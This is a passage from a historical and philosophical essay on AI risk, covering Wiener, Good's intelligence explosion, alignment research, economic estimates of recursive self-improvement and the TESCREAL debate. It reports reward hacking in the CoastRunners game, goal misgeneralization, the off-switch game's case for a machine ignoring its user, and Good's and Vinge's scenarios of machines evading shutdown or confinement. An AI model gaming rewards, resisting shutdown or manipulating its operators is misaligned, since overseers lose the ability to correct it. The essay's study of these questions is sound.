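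Later programs illustrate Wiener's point better than his own examples. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a video game about a boat race, and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. The program had no will in Samuel's sense, but it still failed to do what the researchers wanted because they had rewarded the wrong thing.

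### Friendly AI and alignment

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to design a machine whose goals would stay good for people even if it became far more capable than they are. He ruled out any solution that depended on the machine being stupid or misinformed, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. He therefore started from Wiener's condition that people cannot intervene. He also described the problem of a wish granted too literally, which he called the Devil's Contract. His example was the machine set to work on the Riemann hypothesis, which in his version uses up the whole solar system.

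Wiener's remedy was for people to state the purpose correctly before they start the machine, but Yudkowsky doubted that a short statement could ever be correct. He wanted a machine able to grasp the "internal cognitive complexity" that lets people see at once what is wrong with destroying the solar system. He thought it should attend to what its programmers meant, and ideally act well even if all of them had defined good action wrongly. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagined a device that grants wishes. You ask it to get your mother far away from a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her body clear. Each condition you add to the wish leaves another gap, so he concluded that no wish is safe unless the device shares all your values.

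There is little sign that Yudkowsky got this from Wiener. In the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a contributor was "struck by the strong overlap" between the lecture and Yudkowsky's writings, which suggests that readers there did not already think of Wiener as the source. Stories about badly worded wishes are old and widely known, and they could have led both men to the idea separately, as Darwin could have led both Butler and Marshall to the idea of evolving machines.

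The link to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is much better documented. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, opens with Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine and calls the difficulty the "value alignment problem". Russell quotes the sentence again in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). At a public seminar, he repeated it almost word for word and added "otherwise we're toast", as Long Now's *The purpose that we put into the machine* records. Critch and Russell also credit Wiener, so much of Wiener's present standing as a forerunner is due to Russell and his collaborators.

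Russell's contribution was to question whether people should put a fixed purpose into the machine at all. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that AI has from its beginnings followed a "standard model", in which designers give a system a known objective and the system optimises it. This fails outside the laboratory because people can seldom write down what they want completely and correctly. He proposes a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are, and learns about them from what people do.

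*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, shows why uncertainty about its objective could make a machine easier to control. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting its user by 10 and a 40 per cent chance of harming the user by 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 minus 4). Waiting for permission is worth 6, if the user always recognises a harmful action and stops it. The machine therefore has a reason to leave its off switch under the user's control, which it would not have if it were certain of its objective. This reason weakens as the user's judgement gets worse, and with these numbers the machine expects to do better by ignoring the user if the user is wrong more than four times in ten. Wiener's worry about speed applies here in a new form, because people judging a very fast machine's plans will often be wrong.

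Wiener thought that people might put the wrong purpose into a machine. He did not foresee that, with modern training, a machine might learn the wrong purpose even when people reward the right one. Engineers no longer write most of a system's behaviour by hand. They reward good results, and the system develops whatever tendencies earned the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin in a game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, even though they had rewarded it for reaching the coin.

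### The neutral tool

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about the danger, but they mostly agreed that a machine's purposes come from people. Russell agrees. He wrote in *The New York Times*, in a piece that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted, that machines have no objectives of their own, so we give them ours. Bostrom assumed the same about superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he left it to the designers to specify the machine's original motivations. An article printed with *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine interview with Wiener, quotes the computer scientist Robert Fano comparing a computer to a knife, which people can use to eat or to kill. Philosophers of technology call this view the neutrality thesis, and many reject it.

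They complain that alignment treats AI as a neutral tool that needs only the right instruction. Hecker makes a similar charge against existential risk studies as a whole. Its scholars often describe a technology as "dual-use", meaning that it can serve good or bad ends, but if technology is neutral, that is true of every technology, so the label adds nothing. The neutral view also favours technology. Tools give people more options and save them effort, so a new one looks good by default, and when something goes wrong people blame the user or the designer.

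Heidegger accepted that technology is a means to an end and a human activity, but he thought this description left out the way of seeing that comes with modern technology. An old wooden bridge joins the banks of the Rhine and leaves the river as it was, whereas a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supply of water pressure. He saw the same change in talk of the "supply of patients for a clinic". People who regard technology as neutral overlook this change and respond to each new danger by trying to master the tool better. He described their attitude as "Everything depends on our manipulating technology in a proper manner as a means". In his view, alignment research is another attempt at mastery, and people will try harder to achieve it as AI becomes more frightening.

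The charge is only partly fair. Alignment researchers expect an advanced machine to develop tendencies that nobody asked for, such as resisting being switched off, which nobody expects of a knife. Heidegger's objection also applies equally to every precaution, from the fuse in a plug to a plan to control a superintelligence, so it doesn't help distinguish good precautions from bad ones. The objection is stronger against the assumption that people already have settled purposes and need only pass them on. In Winner's example, the scoring machine changed the purpose that the college examiners started with.

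In his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner used particular objects to argue that technology is not neutral. His most famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to a biographer of Robert Moses, who built them, Moses made them low so that buses could not pass, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from his beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later objected that regulations already kept buses off those roads, so the example is shaky. Winner's example of the tomato harvester is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picked tomatoes more cheaply, but only large farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs had been lost by the end of the 1970s. The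 machine did what its designers wanted, and nobody had plotted against the small farmers.

Winner also argued that some technologies require a particular kind of political authority. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command, even in a democracy. If he is right, the question is what kind of authority a perfectly obedient superintelligence would require, since it would give enormous power to whoever was entitled to instruct it. Success at alignment, in the narrow sense of making the system obey, would make this problem worse.

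Weizenbaum objected to letting computers make certain decisions at all. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished calculation, which follows rules, from judgement, which draws on what a person has learned by having a body, growing up among others and being answerable to them. He concluded that "there are certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", even if they could do them. He was appalled that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby hoped programs like ELIZA might one day treat patients. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was nothing. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because a defendant is owed a decision by someone who can understand what it is to be punished.

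McCarthy's review called the book's moralising vehement and vague, and Weizenbaum did leave it unclear where judgement ends and calculation begins. His fear wasn't new, either. According to Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024), the journalist Gilbert Burck expected computers to "beguile" people into giving up important moral and social decisions. Wiener shared some of this concern, and didn't think that a well-chosen purpose would let people stop thinking. In his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), quoted in The Marginalian (2019), he denied that the future would be a "comfortable hammock" in which robot slaves wait on us, and expected machines to require more honesty and intelligence from us.

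### Whose purpose

Some designers drew practical lessons from the argument that technology is not neutral. Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value-sensitive design in the 1990s. Early in a project, they ask whom the system will affect, including people who never use it. They use interviews and observation to learn what those people care about, and look for technical features that help or hinder those things. In one project, they changed the Mozilla web browser so that users could see more easily when websites were storing data about them. A follower of Winner could welcome this approach but point out that the designers usually get involved after someone has decided to build the system.

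Alignment researchers have moved in the same direction. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that researchers could not solve the technical problem first and choose the values later, because some methods suit some moral views better than others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, disputes Russell's idea that a machine should aim at people's preferences, because preferences leave out much of what people value and different people's preferences conflict. The paper proposes that each system follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. This answers the complaint that alignment researchers never ask whose instructions count.

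Practice is further behind. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of about a thousand people in different countries on how its models should behave on contested subjects. It compared their answers with its rulebook, changed the rulebook in some places, and put off or rejected other changes. More people had a say than before, but the company chose the questions and decided which answers to act on.

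### A triage system

A hospital example can show how much these criticisms differ. Suppose an emergency department buys software to decide the order in which doctors see patients, and gives it the goal of keeping the average wait short. One doctor is free, and two patients are waiting, one with a sprained ankle that will take 10 minutes to treat and one with chest pain that will take an hour. If the doctor sees the ankle patient first, the two wait 0 and 10 minutes, an average of 5. If the doctor sees the chest pain patient first, they wait 0 and 60 minutes, an average of 30. The software sends in the ankle patient first, and does the same with each new quick case that arrives.

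A critic following Wiener would ask whether anyone at the hospital really wants a short average wait, or whether that goal is an imitation of what they do want, such as preventing deaths and lasting harm. He would then look for flaws in that second goal too. If the hospital counts only deaths on its premises, the software can improve the figures by sending dying people home. He would also ask how quickly a nurse with forty people in the waiting room could spot and overrule a bad ranking.

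Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a real error of this kind in 2019. American health systems were using a program to choose patients for extra care, and it predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

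A critic following Winner would ask why only one doctor is on duty, and whether the software helps the managers to keep it that way. Before the hospital bought the software, an experienced nurse set the order and could explain it to an angry relative. Now the order depends on a setting that a manager or the supplier controls. After a few years, the nurses may have lost the skill, and the hospital could not easily go back. These concerns would remain even if the software ranked every patient perfectly. Weizenbaum would add that somebody in pain should be able to ask the person who made her wait to explain why.

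Giving people shared control over the system might satisfy Winner, but it would not be enough to satisfy Wiener. Even if the nurses and the town's patients had chosen the system together and could remove it whenever they liked, it would still send the patient with the ankle injury in first if they had all agreed that its goal should be a short average wait.

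## The intelligence explosion

Software that ranks hospital patients will keep ranking them the same way until somebody changes it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good asked what would happen if a machine could improve itself or design a better machine to replace it. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

### Good's argument

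Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine would be better at it than its designers and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could design a still better one, and so on, until human intelligence was "left far behind". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

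James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good's passage usually leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Chalmers (2010) omits it in *The Singularity*, for example, while Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it. The condition is strange because people would be asking the machine how to control it. If the machine is docile, they have already solved most of the problem, and if it isn't, they can't trust its answer. Wiener wanted people to be sure of a machine's purpose before they switched it on, whereas Good was willing to switch it on and then ask it how to keep it under control.

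Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had described the steps more concretely. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the cost, one equal to a baby, and for a little more, one equal to the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he would have bet against it. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, perhaps by growing larger. But a machine that cared about its goal would still face the alignment problem, because it would have to make sure that its improved self kept the same goal.

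### A line of descent

Good's influence on the AI risk community is easy to trace, unlike Butler's. During the Second World War, Good worked as a statistician with Turing, breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, and Barrat reports that the two talked there about intelligent machines and automatic chess players. Good's 1962 essay begins with Turing's 1950 paper. Turing had predicted in his 1951 talk that thinking machines would outstrip us, and Good added that the machines would take over the design of their successors.

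Historians of the idea often also cite the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge quotes this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but points out that von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress, not of machines more intelligent than people. Von Neumann came much closer to Good's idea in a 1949 lecture, which Muehlhauser excerpts. He said that automata below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler automata, but that those above it can build more complex ones, and the process "can become explosive". The lecture was not published until 1966, after Good's paper, so this may be another case of similar ideas arising independently.

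Writers after Good name their sources. Vinge quotes Good's passage, including its condition, and takes his estimate of when computers would match the brain from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularising, and perhaps coining, the term "recursive self-improvement" when he extended Good's argument. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wrote his paper after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. Bostrom quotes Good near the beginning of *Superintelligence* (2014) and mentions that Good served in Turing's team.

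These writers didn't all make the same claim. In 2007 Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas that people call "the singularity". Kurzweil's is that technology improves at an accelerating and fairly predictable rate, which he supports with long-run charts of falling computing costs. Vinge's is that nobody can predict what happens once there are minds greater than ours. Good's is the loop in which machines design better machines. An end to the trend in computing costs would weaken Kurzweil's claim, but Good's argument doesn't depend on it. Kurzweil and Vinge also conflict, because Kurzweil makes forecasts for a period that Vinge thinks nobody can forecast.

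### From promise to threat

In a 1959 report for IBM, which Muehlhauser quotes, Good expected the explosion to lead either to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people. Three years later he was mostly hopeful. He predicted that medicine would make giant strides every month, and that if America and Russia each built a machine, the two would meet at a summit conference and join into one. The 1965 paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

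Good became more worried with age. In 1970 he explained that people could not rely on cutting off the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. In a biographical note of 1998 he suspected that "survival" in his famous sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing machines from taking over. Hardly anyone saw this note before Barrat found it among Good's papers, so it cannot explain why others had already changed their minds.

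Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he thought that a culture which held back would sooner or later fall to a virus or an asteroid. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) was mostly cheerful. Vinge shows the shift toward concern about risk more clearly than either of them. He objected that Good described the intelligence explosion but "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He thought locking it up would fail because, if it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have nearly two years to plan for every minute of theirs. He thought strict built-in rules would fail too, because a machine without them would be more capable and competitors would prefer it. Vinge named human extinction as one possible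 outcome, though he also imagined a golden age and called himself a technological optimist.

Yudkowsky changed his mind in the same way. As a teenager in 1996 he looked forward to the singularity, and he helped found the Singularity Institute to bring it about. He then concluded that a superintelligence would be good only if somebody made it so. The Singularity Institute later described its task as working out how to make the explosion's consequences "good rather than bad". It dismissed stories of resentful robots and expected the danger to come from machines that were indifferent to people.

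The expectation that a superintelligence would seek power comes from instrumental convergence, not from Good's argument, and it would apply however slowly people had built the machine. An intelligence explosion by itself only makes things happen faster. It would bring cures sooner if the machine had the right purpose, but if the purpose were wrong, people would lose the months in which they might have noticed the mistake, as Wiener's factory owner might have noticed his unsold bottles. The fear of a sudden takeover therefore depends on both arguments, and people can reasonably accept one and reject the other.

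### Dreyfus and the philosophers

Chalmers noted in 2010 that people had discussed the intelligence explosion mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He suspected that its speculative nature had put academics off. Many philosophers also had an argument that seemed to undermine Good's reasoning from the start. Hubert Dreyfus, an American interpreter of Heidegger, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965, the year of Good's paper, and developed it into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

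AI researchers at the time mostly wrote programs that applied explicit rules to symbols. Dreyfus argued that nobody could capture everyday understanding this way. A program that has to make sense of a story about a child's birthday party may store thousands of facts about parties, but it must also know which of them matter in the story. A rule for picking out the relevant facts would itself suit only some situations, so the program would need another rule for when to use that one, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and practical skills, and usually see at once what matters. He took much of this from Heidegger and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. If he was right, the machines of the day could never match a person, and there was little point in asking what would happen if they surpassed one. Dreyfus, who did more than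 any other philosopher to apply Heidegger to computers, thus gave his colleagues a reason to ignore Good's argument.

Dreyfus was largely right about those programs. Decades of writing rules by hand failed to give computers common sense, and today's systems learn from examples instead. As Chalmers noted, Dreyfus had allowed that the brain might be a mechanism that doesn't follow symbolic rules, in which case people might build something like it. But in 1992 Dreyfus doubted learning networks too, because he thought a network would need to share our bodies and needs to generalise as we do. That now looks wrong, because language models have no bodies and can still follow a conversation, find the relevant page in a long report and write working programs. A defender of Dreyfus might answer that they got their common sense from billions of sentences written by people with bodies. That may be true,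 but Good's argument requires only a machine that designs machines well, wherever it got the ability.

### Why returns matter

Good's premises show at most that each machine would be better than the one before, not by how much. The series 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on also rises forever, but it never reaches 2. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points of ability, on any scale. How ability grows after that depends on how each round's gain compares with the last.

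| Each gain, compared with the one before | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 19.4 | just under 20 | just under 20 |
| The same | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.2 times as large | 74 | 260 | 1,867 |

If each gain is half the last, the total can never exceed 20, twice the first gain. If each gain is 1.2 times the last, the total grows without limit. Good's reasoning is compatible with every row of the table, so it does not justify his use of "unquestionably".

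Chalmers made this missing premise explicit and called it a proportionality thesis, meaning that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought denying it was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even after endless rounds, the machine would be only about 21 per cent above where it started.

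Yudkowsky suggested in 1996 that machines might need two years to double their speed, then one year, then six months, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if each gain in intelligence is half the last, this acceleration only makes the machines reach their ceiling sooner. That ceiling could still be dangerously high. If each gain is nine-tenths of the last, the total is ten times the first gain, which might be more than enough for the machines to overpower us. Chalmers pointed out that the thesis need not hold for ever, only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence.

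Critics often focused on parts of the argument other than the proportionality thesis. After hearing Chalmers present the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the IEET website that Chalmers would not define intelligence at, above or far above the human level. The published paper partly addresses this complaint by restating the argument in terms of a single ability, such as programming, instead of intelligence. When a journal printed 26 responses to the paper, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

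In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argued that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. According to the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A supporter of I. J. Good can answer that AI systems could supply the extra researchers, since a company can run thousands of copies of a program. Whether that supply would grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas is an empirical question that philosophers can't settle by analysing the concept of intelligence.

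### The evidence in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, have tried to estimate these quantities. They start from the efficiency of AI methods, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. Greater efficiency affects the pace of discovery directly, by making the next idea easier or harder to find. It also affects the pace indirectly, because better methods produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better methods.

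Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency directly speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent. Suppose it also makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent. The gain in capability then adds 0.5 times 0.8, or 0.4 per cent, for a total of 0.7 per cent. Because this is less than 1 per cent, efficiency keeps improving but its growth rate falls. If the total were above 1 per cent, the growth rate would rise even with no extra people or computers, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

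Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, to estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They calculate that it would reach this threshold if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. This estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which can be wrong. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is a reason to treat the 9 per cent with caution. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

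In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so there is some reason to doubt the exact figure. Yet in a system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model, the company said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

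The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, the pace would rise by only about 35 per cent. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. And if people hand over the easiest work first, the remaining work may be what limits progress.

Cunningham and colleagues describe several such bottlenecks. If training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, the total computing needed falls by only about half. Further improvements to that process save almost nothing. Experiments may be another limit, because even a brilliant researcher has to wait for results. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments rather than on final training runs. AI might also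 mainly speed up work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and speed up much less of what the wider economy needs. However, a company whose AI sells well can buy more computers, which eases some of these limits.

The pace of progress alone does not show whether AI self-improvement is amplifying itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. An outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person, and self-improvement amplifies itself if the gains from one development cycle produce larger gains in the next. In this model, progress can be fast without any amplification, for instance because research is very productive, and amplification can begin before anybody sees progress speed up. Neither a rise from 1 to 26 per cent nor the lack of a doubling therefore proves whether an explosion has started.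 Better evidence would be the share of technical advances that AI systems produce and what laboratories spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues have asked the companies to publish both.

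## Transhumanism and the wish to surpass the human

Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits, whereas Good and Vinge asked what would happen once machines surpassed people. Several founders of the AI risk community were transhumanists before they became afraid of AI, and some critics think this past still determines what the community wants to save.

### From Haldane to the Singularity Institute

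In February 1923 J. B. S. Haldane read a paper called *Daedalus* to a society in Cambridge. He expected biologists to take control of human evolution, chiefly through ectogenesis, or growing embryos outside the womb. Politicians had always had to fit institutions to human nature, but Haldane thought selective breeding might one day change people's character as quickly as their institutions. Bell and Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, find that most transhumanists since have shared his conviction that redesigning people will achieve more than reforming laws or governments.

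J. D. Bernal, a younger colleague and a Marxist, went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He imagined that people would spend 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, occupied with dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then give them new senses and replace their organs with mechanical parts. Eventually their brains would be linked electrically in a "multiple individual", nearly immortal because new members would keep joining. Bernal saw that altered people might dominate or exterminate the rest. He suggested that the altered people move into space and leave the Earth as a human zoo, managed so well that its inhabitants would not notice they were in one.

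The biologist Julian Huxley, who made the word "transhumanism" known in the 1950s, would probably have rejected much of what it came to mean. He hoped that humanity would transcend itself with "man remaining man", thought biology set limits that nobody could pass, and had little interest in space.

Bell and Taillandier describe how transhumanism's centre shifted from Britain to the United States, its politics from socialism to liberalism, and its technological focus from biology towards computing. The Iranian-American writer Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, was active midway through this change. In the 1970s he expected computer networks to make governments unnecessary and medicine to make people immortal, and he called his followers "UpWingers" because they were neither left nor right. According to *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, people who think this way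 rely on greater intelligence to solve all other problems, and their ideas are now highly influential in large technology companies and the US government.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that might make such hopes practical. They would be able to build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves, and repair old or frozen bodies cell by cell. He also warned that self-copying machines and thinking machines both threatened life on Earth. In 2002, Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of Drexler's nanotechnology first in his list of existential risks. Bostrom therefore got both the hope and the fear partly from Drexler.

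In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy*, from which the Extropians took their name. The Extropians wanted intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit, and trusted free markets more than governments to bring this about. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were active among them in the 1990s. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Its declaration that year said it would be tragic if needless prohibitions kept people from the benefits of technology, or if a disaster involving technology wiped out intelligent life. Yudkowsky and two supporters incorporated the Singularity Institute in July 2000, when he still looked forward to the singularity.

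Transhumanism therefore passes the test of shared people and institutions far more clearly than Butler, Ellul or Winner does. It also passes the test of acknowledged ancestry, because Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanism discusses Haldane, Bernal and Huxley.

### Three posthuman futures

Transhumanists wanted different futures. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) distinguishes Promethean, spontaneous and scalar versions, and connects each with a different liberal idea of who makes history. In the Promethean future, individuals remake themselves and accept no limit on their freedom to do so. In the spontaneous future, nobody plans the outcome, because markets combine knowledge scattered among many people. In the scalar future, people rationally add up everyone's interests over the long term and act on the total.

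Each version of transhumanism has a different worst outcome. Someone who has paid a company to freeze his body after death should fear that the freezer will fail. An Extropian who trusts markets should fear a government ban. Someone who adds up interests over millions of years should fear extinction most, because it would leave no further interests to count. The AI risk community mostly adopted this third view, and it often quarrels with heirs of the other two. Max More, for example, rejected the authority of states, while Nick Bostrom came to favour global control of dangerous technology. A second essay by Taillandier, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, sorts transhumanist visions into libertarian, liberal and conservative ones. "Conservative" fits people who might willingly give up the human body but want above all to preserve intelligence and civilisation.

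### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, named this family of movements TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect the singularity, and cosmists hope that minds will spread through the universe and remake it. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements supply much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. They also claim that the movements share people and ideas, descend from eugenics and are already doing harm. The evidence for these claims varies greatly in quality.

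The claim about people is largely true. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres notes that Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, invested early in the AI company DeepMind and co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk. But Torres weakens the case by counting as a "TESCREAList" anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements. This definition includes both a transhumanist who is also a cosmist and an effective altruist who is also a longtermist, though the two need not share any beliefs.

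James Hughes, who runs the IEET, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. They were still arguing this on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Hughes co-founded the IEET with Bostrom and argues for a left-wing transhumanism. His career is evidence that the movements have people in common and that those people can differ in their politics.

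The claim about shared ideas is partly right. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* grants that Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it to go faster, both think that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely decide the future, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Republicans and Democrats would likewise seem to have much in common to a medieval peasant. Brennan objects that Torres then treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Gebru and Torres have an answer. According to Globaia's digest of their paper, their claim is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, and they accept that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies.

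The argument for AI risk doesn't depend on transhumanism. If a machine with the wrong purpose could act too fast for anyone to correct it, even a person who wants humanity to stay exactly as it is has good reason to be afraid. But transhumanism can affect how much someone would sacrifice to prevent the disaster. Torres quotes Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people might be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that there should be enough survivors to reproduce, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. That is true, but their aim wasn't usually to preserve humanity's chance of reaching the stars. Yudkowsky's remark is good evidence of his own values, but weak evidence of what thousands of other worried people value.

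Transhumanism's descent from eugenics is well documented. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Haldane wanted to prevent the birth of an "inefficient one per cent", and FM-2030 wanted a world centre to choose which children people should have. Some friendly historians have played this down. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, complains that the word "eugenics" never appears in the 424 pages of Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk*, a history of how people came to think about human extinction. Moynihan calls Haldane's programme the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". Yet eugenicists were among those who worried most about the end of humanity. Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics "humanity will gradually destroy itself".

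Harper's complaint is fair. However, Harper quotes Haldane as writing that only ectogenesis had saved civilisation from the fertility of "less desirable" people, but in *Daedalus* that sentence comes from an imaginary essay by a rather stupid undergraduate of the future. Haldane shared the worry to some extent, but the quotation alone does not prove it.

It is harder to show that eugenic attitudes passed from these men to the people who now build or fear AI. Eugenics was common among British scientists of the time, and Ronald Fisher, whom Harper also cites, helped to found modern statistics. If having eugenicists among its founders were enough to discredit a field, much of statistics and genetics would be discredited too. Gebru and Torres therefore need evidence that the attitudes persist, and they have some. In 1996 Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less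 intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur in the same message. He apologised in 2023, but Torres objects that he didn't withdraw the claim about intelligence. Effective altruism's central organisation also once tested a system for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

Other evidence is weaker than it looks. Torres quotes a passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper about the danger that less intelligent people will have more children. But Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had been rising, and that other developments would overtake human evolution before it had much effect. Harper thinks some of Torres's accusations are hyperbolic. One reply, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the same method to the critics and traces their talk of secular religion to twentieth-century Christian theology. Both sides risk the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by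 its origins.

Gebru and Torres's last claim is that the pursuit of AGI already harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while talk of safety helps companies avoid being held responsible. They want researchers to build systems with defined tasks instead, because engineers can test those for safety. The American program that underestimated how ill Black patients were is a problem for part of this argument, because it had one defined task and had nothing to do with hopes for a posthuman future. But it also supports their remedy, since Obermeyer's group could find the fault only because they knew what the program was supposed to predict.

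Whether the ideology causes the harm depends on what companies would have done without it. Torres admits that Microsoft and Google want profits but says this is only part of the explanation. Transhumanist ideas probably mattered most at the beginning, when few ordinary investors would have funded AGI. Now that AI earns large sums, companies would have a motive to keep building it even if every transhumanist gave up those ideas.

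### Ćirković's defence

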